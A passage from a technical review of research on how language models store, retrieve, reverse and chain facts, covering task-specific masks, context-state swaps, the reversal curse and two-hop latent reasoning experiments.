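They concluded that models store facts separately for different tasks. They also used the masks to study chain of thought. In tests of Gemma-2-9B on the countries of landmarks, removing the parts marked for a task lowered accuracy on that task by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. Removing the most damaging set of parts marked for another task lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with written reasoning. They interpret these results to mean that reasoning helps because it reaches the copies of a fact stored for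 other tasks.

The masks were optimised to leave direct answers in other tasks unchanged, but not to preserve written reasoning. When the same parts also matter for written reasoning, another possible reading of the second comparison is that they are less tied to one task than the results for direct answers suggest.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

The separation was clearer for generation tasks, in which the model has to produce the answer, than for discrimination tasks such as multiple choice, in which it only has to recognise it. Elhelo and colleagues scored how entangled each set of parts was with other facts and tasks. A score of 0 means that removing the set destroys the target and affects nothing else. The average was 0.11 for generation and 0.21 for discrimination.

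Co-emergence also depended on which task the model learned first. If the model first learned to produce a fact, the fact appeared on time in other tasks in 40% to 90% of cases, excluding true-or-false judgements. If it first learned to recognise the fact in a multiple-choice task, the range was 3% to 42%. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognition requires less knowledge. A weak association between France and Paris may be enough for the model to choose Paris over Hanoi, but not enough to produce Paris from the whole vocabulary. A fact's failure to carry over from recognition to other tasks is therefore weak evidence for separate stores.

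Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the same asymmetry under more controlled conditions. They fine-tuned eight models on statements of invented facts, with no questions in the training text, and tested them after each pass through it. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The order was reversed in the OLMo-3 checkpoints, where true-or-false judgements emerged last, but the early checkpoints could not yet do that task for any facts. The fine-tuned models could do both tasks from the start, so their order is better evidence of how much knowledge each task requires.

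When Davidson and colleagues continued training with a new answer in place of the old one, the models began to produce the new answer but accepted both as true. This could happen if there were two stores and only one had changed, or if a single store held links to both answers. With a single store, generation would return the answer with the stronger link, and verification would accept any answer whose link was above a certain strength. This could also explain why deleting parameters harms open answers more than multiple choice, as *The Benchmark Illusion* reports.

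 The gap appeared in every combination of model and dataset that *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) covers, including models from three families.

### Learning a request form before learning the fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to give it in a certain form, which usually happen together. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and the capitals of invented countries.

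In the first stage of training, Jang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 1,000 capitals written as plain statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including a question, an instruction and a short label such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, they trained both copies on the same text, which gave the capitals of 1,000 new countries only as statements. They then asked for 300 of the new capitals in various forms. Except for the plain statement, none of these forms had appeared in either stage. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over eight training runs.

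| Request form | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |

Judging by the first row, the copy that had seen only statements learned the new capitals as well as the other copy did, but it could not give a single one as a list item. Training four times as long on the new facts left that score at 0.000. The copy lacked training on other forms, which didn't have to involve true facts or even capitals. A first stage with the wrong capitals raised the list score to 0.639, and one with currencies raised it to 0.900. As with the varied biographies, what the model learned from some facts carried over to others.

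The benefit was limited, as "X's capital is" and "X capital:" stayed difficult and one paraphrase got slightly worse. For the copy trained on statements, success depended mainly on the last few words before the answer. Changing the list item to "- Capital of X is" raised that copy's score from 0.000 to 0.948.

### Swapping the context state

That pattern led Jang and colleagues to examine the vector at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state. When they replaced the failing list request's context state at layer 4 of 24 with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse swap, which put the list request's state into the plain statement, lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

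A state taken from a request about the same country might already contain something about its capital. So they also borrowed states from requests about other countries, and accuracy was still 0.951. Since a state from another country cannot supply the right capital, the answer must come from elsewhere in the network. States from requests about currencies worked almost as well, at 0.946. (The countries in this experiment had no trained currencies, however, so the test does not show that the model could have chosen correctly between two stored facts about one country.)

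Part of the effect comes from the word "is". The state at the end of "The weather today is", which mentions no country, restored accuracy to 0.734 at layer 4 but only to 0.018 at layer 6. At layer 6, the state's usefulness depended on whether the model had processed an entity, but not on which one.

Adding a single fixed vector to the context state also reproduces much of the effect. The researchers computed this vector by subtracting the state for "The value of X:" from the state for "The value of X is", so it contains nothing about capitals. Adding it raised the list score from 0.000 to 0.921. A vector computed from people's names in a model trained on birth years worked nearly as well for capitals, and the reverse was also true.

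In the last experiment, Jang and colleagues again trained the model on plain statements of new facts, but during training on most of these statements they pushed the context state towards the one that another form of request would produce. They then tested the model without any intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to compute the push, was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after ordinary training and 0.100 after pushes in random directions. A plausible explanation is that training ties a fact to whatever context state is present at the time, so training with a wider range of states lets more forms of request retrieve the fact.

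The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model. It scored 0.603 on the list form without any special first stage, and random pushes alone raised its score on "The capital of X:" from 0.482 to 0.722. It had probably already learned several ways to retrieve a fact during pretraining.

### Separate copies or separate routes?

Elhelo and colleagues find parts of the network that matter for one fact in one task, whereas Jang and colleagues find a state that makes many facts accessible at once. These results are compatible if the masks identify parts that retrieve a fact rather than parts that store copies of it.

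Suppose a model stores Ana's marriage to Ben in one shared entry. A group of neurons in earlier layers responds to an open question about Ana's spouse and produces the key for that entry. A second group produces the same key for a multiple-choice question. If the first group is removed, the model fails only on the open question, so the group is necessary for that form of question and specific to it. Copying the group's activity into a question without Ana's name recreates the key, and the shared entry returns Ben. The group is therefore also sufficient to produce the answer, although it stores nothing about Ben.

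A mask could never include the shared entry, because removing that entry would damage both tasks, which the specificity term penalises. The same term excludes any general route that serves many facts, such as the direction that Jang and colleagues found. Allowing masks to overlap does not solve this problem, since the specificity term still rewards separation. The masks show that the model relies on parts specific to one fact and one task, but not that shared parts are absent.

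Elhelo and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if tasks shared one store but each had its own readout, removing a readout would harm every fact in that task, and removing the store would harm the fact in every task. They observed neither effect, so whatever the masks removed must depend on both the fact and the task. They say that a readout that depends on both already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion is the same whether the masks removed storage or readout.

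The distinction does matter for whether there is one copy of the fact to correct or several, since neurons can identify a question about Ana's spouse without containing the answer. But their argument is stronger as a claim about access. If a model needs a separate route for each combination of fact and task, then storing a fact once does not make it available to every computation that needs it, and the entry is not fully modular.

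A useful control would run the mask search on two wordings of the same open question. If the parts it found for each wording were as cleanly separated as those for different tasks, the separation would reflect redundancy in the network, or the power of the search, more than the difference between tasks. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a similar check, repeating the search within one task after excluding the parts already found, but leave it for future work. Another test would combine the two methods by removing the parts that a mask marks for an open question about France, then inserting a context state from a question about another country. If the model answered "Paris" again, the mask had probably removed a route to the stored answer.

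The studies also differ in ways that could make both conclusions right. Jang and colleagues used models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, which saw each new fact about eleven times, always in the same form, and so had no opportunity to learn a separate copy for another form. Elhelo and colleagues searched models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that had learned famous facts from ordinary text. The capital of France may appear in articles, quizzes and exam questions, so these models could have stored it more than once. Most of the forms that Jang and colleagues compared would also count as different wordings of one task in the other study. Jang and colleagues did not test whether a borrowed state can carry a fact from a statement to a multiple-choice question.

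### Request forms in larger models

Sensitivity to punctuation seems to fade in larger models with broader training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural rewordings and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests.

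The surrounding context still affected recall. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, about 100 words on average. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But when they answered questions without the passage or written reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts.

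Those figures exaggerate the effect of request form. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly, and two of the four reversed the fact. On ordinary questions in the original direction, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The passage may also help a model infer an answer that it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Even so, the gap suggests that large models store some facts that they do not recall when asked a plain question.

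Less popular facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of those encoded facts. For the most-visited pages, it had encoded 99.5% of the facts and directly recalled 84.6% of those. This fits the biography experiments, where a fact that had appeared in only one setting was difficult for the model to use in another.

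When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was at most 20%. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by retrieving what is already stored. It could do so by producing a better cue for a single entry or by reaching a second copy of the fact, and these figures are consistent with both.

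## Why can a model recall B from A but not A from B?

A reversed question swaps the cue and the answer. As the table of Ana and Ben showed, a key-value layer needs a separate entry to answer it. An explanation must account for why training on one direction doesn't create that entry, even in models trained on many pairs of sentences such as "Ana's husband is Ben" and "Ben's wife is Ana". Another question is whether different training could lead a model to store the marriage once and recall it from either name.

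### Fictitious celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent people with distinctive descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. The name always came before the description for 30 of these people and after it for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

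| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is partly an effect of the scoring, since a model can more easily match a name exactly than a long description.)

A model may have partly learned a fact even if it answers wrongly, so Berglund and colleagues also gave the model a description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuning runs on four sizes of GPT-3, so they detected no sign that training had moved the models towards the reversed answer.

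Models learn most of their facts from ordinary text, so the researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. When they asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had produced and asked it to name a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs, and 28% of all attempts were correct on average. It may have scored lower on this second question because it had learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

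Berglund and colleagues suspect that few texts mention the parent first, though they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. They also point out that a large and varied training set contains many facts in both orders, which can hide the reversal curse without removing it.

The same models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt, where attention can reach both names, even though they could not reverse facts stored in their weights. When the prompt gave three worked examples followed by the statement, every size of GPT-3 answered the reversed question correctly at least 96% of the time.

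### One gradient step

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the next token in the training text more probable. A minimal associative memory shows what such a step does to the reversed fact. Let W be a square matrix with a row for each cue and a column for each answer, so that Wᵢⱼ is the score that cue i gives to answer j. A softmax turns each row into probabilities:

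p(j | i) = exp(Wᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Wᵢₖ)

Training on "Ana → Ben" raises p(Ben | Ana). This probability depends only on Ana's row, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes that row and no other:

ΔW(Ana, j) = η × (1 − p(j | Ana)) if j is Ben

ΔW(Ana, j) = −η × p(j | Ana) for every other j

Suppose the vocabulary consists of four names, all the scores start at 0 and η is 1. Each name then begins with a probability of 0.25. After one step, Ana's row has 0.75 for Ben and −0.25 for the other three names, and p(Ben | Ana) has risen to about 0.475. Ben's row still contains only zeros, so p(Ana | Ben) is still 0.25. Further steps can bring p(Ben | Ana) as close to 1 as we like without changing Ben's row.

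In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this case to illustrate a more general result. They replace the rows and columns with fixed random vectors, one for each token, and let the score be xᵀΘy for a cue x, an answer y and a trainable matrix Θ. A training step on "Ana → Ben" now changes the reversed score in proportion to the overlap between the two names' vectors. Random vectors hardly overlap in a space of many dimensions, so the change is close to zero. They prove that training can make the loss on the trained facts as small as we like while the loss on a reversed fact stays large, even if the training data contain both directions of every other pair.

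They also prove a version of this result for a one-layer transformer that reads three-token statements such as "A → B" and "B ← A". The probability of the right answer approaches 1 for statements in the training set but never exceeds 1/M for their unseen reversals, where M is the vocabulary size. The model therefore does no better than a random guess on the reversals.

The proof assumes that every entity is a single token, that the weights start at zero and that training adjusts the matrix of token-to-token scores directly. It also assumes that the arrow does not attend to itself, so in a one-layer model the prediction after "B ←" depends only on B and would be the same after "B →". Such a model cannot apply the rule that one arrow reverses the other, so its failure is weak evidence about models that can.

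Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained 24-layer transformers, on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. The models again did no better than guessing on the missing directions, and the scores for those directions stayed near zero. But 140 examples is a small set for learning a general rule, and other researchers have since had more success with thousands.

### Why multiple choice can hide the problem

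The gradient step explains why a model lacks the backward link. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) show how the missing link affects answers to open and multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models on facts about celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues, then tested them with both kinds of question. The table gives the range of scores when the question contained a description and the model had to supply or choose the name.

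| Order in training | Open question | Choice of four names |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

(The open scores measure how many words of the right answer the response contained.)

The first row looks like a partial fix, since the models usually picked out a person they could not name unprompted. The second row is stranger, because the models could name the person when asked directly but did about as well as guessing when given four names to choose from.

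To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question supplied a description, between 71% and 97% of the facts they wrote began with a name. This pattern, which the researchers call a bias in recall, suggests that the models look up what each of the four people did and compare the results with the description. That method works only if training has stored descriptions under names. For example, one model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, but in the multiple-choice test it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work, and chose him.

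Four forward lookups, one for each name on the list, would produce the scores in the first row without any link from the description to the name. Those scores therefore don't establish Lin and colleagues' claim that models have learned the equivalence of A and B and are merely poor at recalling backwards. Their account explains the second row more convincingly. There, the model has a usable link but doesn't use it, because the form of the request leads it to start from the other end.

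### Training a model to fill in either end

If next-token training creates only the link from A to B, a simple remedy is to train the link from B to A as well. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) proposed reverse training, in which the model also trains on text with its words or longer segments in reverse order. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object that such methods avoid the underlying problem, because the model still stores the two directions separately.

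Another remedy is to hide part of the statement without changing its order. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared three training objectives in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They call A the source of a fact and B its target, regardless of which comes first in the question.

- In next-token prediction, the model trains on "A > B" from left to right in the usual way.
- In masked language modelling, the model sees the statement with some tokens hidden and learns to restore them from the text on both sides.
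- In masked fine-tuning, a left-to-right model first reads the statement with a blank in it, such as "blank > B", and then learns to write out the full statement, "A > B".

One of their benchmarks comes from *Latent learning* (2025). It has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, so that "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". Training includes both directions of 19,800 facts and only the forward direction of another 200, and the test covers the reverse of those 200. The table also shows results for comparisons between nonsense entities and for the fictitious celebrities.

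| Training | Simple reversals | Nonsense entities | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Masked language modelling | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Either masked method, source never hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns don't show which masked method is better, because Coda-Forno and colleagues used BERT-Large for one and Gemma-3 4B for the other. In the last row, where they hid relations and targets but never sources, the models could not answer a single reversed question. In masked fine-tuning, such a model still has to write A when it completes the statement, but it can copy A from the text it has just read, so it never has to recover A from B.

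The masked methods therefore seem to work by training the link from B to A. In the matrix example, hiding "Ana" and leaving "Ben" visible adds p(Ana | Ben) to the training objective, so the gradient step changes Ben's row.

This explanation leaves a gap, though. A model that learns to fill in "blank is B" has practised recalling A from B, but only with the blank on the left. The reversed question, "B is blank", puts it on the right. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain the transfer for a one-layer model. The contribution of B to the score for A at the blank is:

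α × Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is the attention from the blank to B. With relative position encodings, which are common in current models, the distance between two tokens affects α but not Y, so both word orders use the same link. Jeon and colleagues prove that training on "blank is B" strengthens this link. They also prove, under assumptions about how the attention vectors are distributed, that the attention scores in the two orders tend to rise and fall together.

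The links from A to B, Y(B, A), and from B to A are separate numbers. So a masked model can use one entry for both word orders when recalling in one direction, but it needs a second entry to recall in the other. According to *DiffER* (2026), diffusion language models also often fail to infer the inverse relation "child" even when they have memorised the corresponding fact about the parent.

### One record or two?

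Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the internal states of models that could answer reversed questions. If such a model stored each fact as a declarative unit, its states for "A > B" and "B < A" should be more similar than its states for unrelated facts. For 20 facts, they recorded the feed-forward layers' coefficients at the answer position and measured the angles between them. With both masked methods, the angle between the forward and reversed versions of a fact was large.

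Two states can be far apart and still have a fixed relationship. In some models of word meaning, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". A model might likewise have one standard step from any fact to its reversal. To test this, the researchers computed two kinds of difference, where h stands for the recorded state:

Δ(reversal) = h(A > B) − h(B < A)

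Δ(other) = h(A > B) − h(another fact)

They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If reversal had its own characteristic step, the classifier should succeed, whereas a score near 50% would mean that it could find none. After masked fine-tuning, it could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mainly confused them with steps to other facts about the same source. (The paper contradicts itself about which method groups facts more strongly by subject, so little should rest on that difference.)

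Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. They acknowledge that their classifier could detect only linear structure, so a more complicated mapping between the directions may exist. Another problem is that they compared states at the answer position, which reflect both the cue and the answer, and "Ana's husband" and "Ben's wife" differ in both. Even if the model stored the fact only once, retrieving it from Ana and from Ben might produce very different states there. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how the model accesses a fact than about how many times it stores it.

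The collapse to 0% is stronger evidence for separate entries for the two directions. Those models had learned the forward facts, so a single record readable in both directions should have given them the reversed answers too. Even this is not conclusive, because a model that never practises recalling sources might be unable to read a shared record in reverse.

### One embedding for each concept

Wang and Sun looked for conditions under which an ordinary transformer does learn to reverse facts. Instead of using names, they gave each entity and each relation its own trainable embedding. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, and the model had to predict the object. There were six relations, each with an inverse. The training data contained every fact in both directions for one group of entities, but only one direction of each fact for a second group. They then tested the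 model on the missing directions.

The models succeeded, as measured by mean reciprocal rank. This metric gives 1 when the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third and so on, then averages these values. Wang and Sun's models, which had between 1 and 18 layers, scored from 0.81 to 0.98, and scores were generally higher when more entities appeared in both directions. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the test itself, but guessing among the thousands of entities would have scored close to zero.

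The models learned the reversal even though none of the training facts in the second group used B as the cue for A. In the matrix example, a gradient step on "Ana → Ben" leaves Ben's row unchanged. The results differ because training here also moved the entities' own vectors, while the matrix example and the proof with random vectors both hold the representations of the names fixed.

A formula shows why this could matter. Suppose that a model scores the fact "Ana's husband is Ben" as aᵀMb, where a and b are the vectors for Ana and Ben and the matrix M represents "husband". Transposing a number leaves it unchanged, so:

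aᵀMb = bᵀMᵀa

If the model has learned from other couples that the matrix for "wife" is Mᵀ, the right-hand side is its score for "Ben's wife is Ana". Any change to the two vectors that raises one score raises the other equally. The model stores the marriage in the vectors for Ana and Ben and can retrieve it with either matrix, so it doesn't need a second entry.

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found signs of this structure in transformers they trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. The training text gave full names, as in "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". For half of the families, it left out the facts about fathers and mothers, which the models had to infer from the facts about sons, daughters and other relatives.

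All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could supply the missing ones. The outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training and so discourages pure memorisation. All the models with weak decay failed. With stronger decay, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy on the missing facts, while others that differed only in their random starting point still failed.

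Kim and colleagues compared one successful model with one that had failed. For each relation, they fitted a matrix that scored pairs of family members from their vectors in the middle layers. In the successful model, these matrices picked out the right relative more than 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. They could also find wives by transposing the matrix for "husband". The failed model had no such structure. The comparison covers only one model of each kind and does not prove that the structure caused the success, but it matches what the formula predicts.

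### When entities have names

Wang and Sun next gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. By default, ten entities shared each first name and ten shared each surname. Standard transformers now had 0.0% accuracy on reversed facts, whatever their depth.

The researchers trace this to conceptual binding, the ability to connect everything that belongs to one concept while keeping it apart from others. They argue that transformers fall short in two ways. One is inconsistency. When a text mentions Ben, the lower layers combine the parts of his name into a vector that represents him. When the model is about to answer "Ben", the upper layers form a vector that produces the name. Next-token training does not require these two vectors to match, so what the model learns about Ben as an answer may not be available when he is the cue. (A two-hop question requires the same change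 of role from its bridge entity.)

The other shortcoming is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Suppose that Ana Smith and Eva Smith both appear in a training step. A feed-forward layer builds their vectors, a and b, from the same value rows, with coefficients α for Ana and β for Eva. If L is the loss and η the learning rate, one step changes Ana's vector by:

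Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term moves Ana's vector in the direction that reduces the loss for her. The second adds a correction meant for Eva, which grows with the overlap between their coefficients. If α is (1,1,0) and β is (0,1,1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1, so Eva's correction reaches Ana's vector at half the strength of Ana's own. The derivation covers a single layer and holds the coefficients constant, but the distortion can accumulate over many layers.

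To test the first explanation, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. They divided the network into a recognition module, which turns names into vectors, and a semantic module above it. The semantic module learned to predict the recognition module's vector for the answer instead of the answer's name. This design is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The vector the model learns to predict when Ben is the answer is now the same one that represents him when he is the cue. With one layer in each module, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.86.

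Performance fell to 0.23 with three recognition layers and eighteen semantic ones, as the second explanation would predict. In deeper models, it dropped almost to zero when twenty entities shared each part of a name. Widening the network helped only a little. It helped much more to replace the recognition module's last feed-forward layer with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each input. The ordinary recognition module in this comparison had almost as many parameters as the one with the memory layer, so capacity does not explain the difference. Memory layers did not help standard transformers that predicted names, which suggests inconsistency has to be solved first.

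These experiments support both explanations but do not offer a practical fix. The memory layer in effect gives every name its own embedding, which restores the conditions in which reversal had already worked. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to know in advance where in the text each concept's representation forms. They also assumed that each name refers to one concept, and say that their memory layer would hinder learning if an entity had two names.

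### Reversal without reversed examples

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the standard architecture and the standard next-token objective, and changed only the training text. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of statement:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
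- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these uses Bob's name as a cue for Alice, and only the first contains information about whom she married. The model still answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly for about 50% of the couples, compared with about 0% for a model trained only on the forward facts.

The last two statements form what the researchers call an identity bridge, since they map each person back to the same person. To see how this can help, consider a matrix of scores for one couple, with the score that leads from Bob to Alice still open:

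| Cue | Score for Alice | Score for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The 1 in the upper right is the marriage, and the other two are the identities. Many values of x are compatible with the training data. In a transformer, however, such a matrix is the product of two weight matrices, and gradient descent on a product favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm of this matrix is:

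√(4 + (1 − x)²)

With the identities, the nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x, the entry for the reverse link, is 0. It falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training tends to fill in the reverse link. Without the identities, the other two entries are 0 and the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse link stays empty.

This sketch leaves out the relation, which has to determine whether the output is Alice or Bob when both have the same score. Ma and colleagues prove that it does so in a one-layer transformer, but they assume that the vector for "wife" is exactly the opposite of the vector for "husband". The inverse relation is therefore built into the model before training, and the model learns to apply it to particular couples.

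The result in the Llama model was also fragile. When the researchers replaced the statement about Alice's husband with the more natural "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. For about 60% of the couples, it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from close to 100% for names of one token to about 50% for two tokens and 10% for three. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that reversal becomes difficult when the model has to assemble an entity from parts of a name.

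### Two entries and one rule

Coda-Forno and colleagues describe models that seem to store each direction separately, whereas Wang and Sun describe transformers that learn reversal as a general rule. These findings are compatible because the training conditions differed. Coda-Forno and colleagues used masked training in which nothing encouraged a model to connect the two directions. In Wang and Sun's work, each entity had one stable vector. Separate entries may therefore usually result from current training rather than from a limit of transformers.

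In Ma and colleagues' proof, the link from Alice to Bob and the link from Bob to Alice occupy separate places in the weight matrix, yet a model that learns one also learns the other. A declarative unit can therefore consist of two records, as long as they stay connected so that a later change to one also changes the other. Nobody has shown that this connection exists in the masked models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

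It is less clear what makes a model learn the rule. Wang and Sun's models learned it when 2,500 entities appeared in both directions, but next-token training failed on the simple reversal benchmark, although its 1,000 entities appeared in 19,800 two-way pairs. The experiments differed in training length, regularisation and which tokens the model had to predict, and no study has varied these one at a time. In runs by Kim and colleagues, models trained with the same data and settings sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a few failed runs are weak evidence that a method cannot work.

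All the successes without reversed examples come from small models and invented facts, mostly with short or artificial names. Real names are often several tokens long and share parts with many other names, and reversal was hardest under these conditions. When a large pretrained model answers a reversed question correctly, it may have learned the general rule, or its training text may have contained the fact in both directions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need facts that the model has seen in only one direction, which they can seldom verify without access to the training data.

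## Can a model chain two facts that it learned separately?

To answer "Where was Ana's spouse born?" without writing anything first, a model has to recall that Ana's spouse is Ben and then that Ben was born in Oslo. Ben is the answer to the first step and becomes the cue for the second, as in a reversed question, but within a single pass through the network. If a model can do this with facts from unrelated texts, it can use the fact about Ben's birthplace in a computation that training never paired with that fact. This would be good evidence that stored facts can be reused, provided that the model actually took both steps.

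### Why the facts have to be invented

A model that answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have looked up John Lennon and then his wife, or it may have learned a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono, because many texts mention them together. Researchers can discard questions that a model answers correctly from only half of the wording, but they cannot reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for every sentence that reveals an answer.

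With invented facts, the experimenters write every sentence that the model sees about them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. (The names are ordinary words because each had to fit in a single token.)

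The researchers used 450 of the triplets to show the models how to chain two facts. For these, the training data contained both facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243 triplets, the models trained only on the separate facts and were tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 paraphrases of each question, the training set contained 68,580 question-answer pairs.

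Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o learned the single facts almost perfectly. They answered most of the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. Without writing out that step, all four did no better than chance.

Accuracy can miss partial learning, so Balesni and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that Llama and Qwen gave to the right answers. Throughout training, the loss on these answers was nearly the same as the loss on answers shuffled among the questions. There was therefore no sign that the models gave Showing, the birthplace of Russ's spouse, a higher probability than another city from the test set. Removing the chain-of-thought examples from the training mixture did not help either. The models became much worse at written reasoning, and their direct answers stayed at chance.

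The written answers show that both facts were in the weights and that the models interpreted the question correctly. The models therefore failed at accessing the facts, which could happen if the facts were stored in the wrong layers, in the wrong format, or as associations tied to particular entities.

### Two attempts to repair the chain

If order were the only problem, the model should succeed far more often. With facts scattered at random over the layers, the first would come before the second about half of the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts more than once.

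Balesni and colleagues tried to make Llama, which has 32 layers, store the facts in the layer order needed to chain them. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the facts about spouses, then only layers 12 to 24 on the facts about birthplaces, and then the whole network on the two-hop demonstrations. After two rounds of this, the loss on the test questions had fallen slightly but was still close to chance. The procedure also damaged recall of the single facts, so the test was somewhat crude.

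Their other intervention aimed at the bridge entity. During training on two-hop questions, they added a second objective:

L = L(next token) + c × L(bridge)

The new term applies to h, the vector in layer 10 at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". They tried two versions:

- The logit lens multiplies h by the model's output matrix and penalises the model unless the top of the resulting ranking is "Hay".
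- The embed lens rewards h for pointing in the same direction as the input embedding of "Hay".

Neither version raised accuracy. The bridge term fell to zero on the training questions, but the models did not learn to form the bridge entity on new ones. The experiment therefore did not test whether the second lookup would still fail with Hay present in layer 10. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that the objective encourages a model to produce the bridge entity but not to use it. They report the two interventions separately, although the chain in the table of Ana and Ben needs both the right order and a readable format.

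### Facts that share a document or a prompt

When the two facts instead appeared in the same training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing," Llama could answer some of the two-hop questions directly. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training can link "Russ" to "Showing" without a second lookup, because the model predicts "Showing" with "Russ" in its context.

Putting details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. Facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance, though the loss was still slightly better than for random answers. However, a model that had learned only which cities share a document with Russ could pick the right city a quarter of the time when the document covers four couples. Scores above chance are therefore weak evidence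 of chaining here, and they fit an entity-bound association from Russ to Showing just as well.

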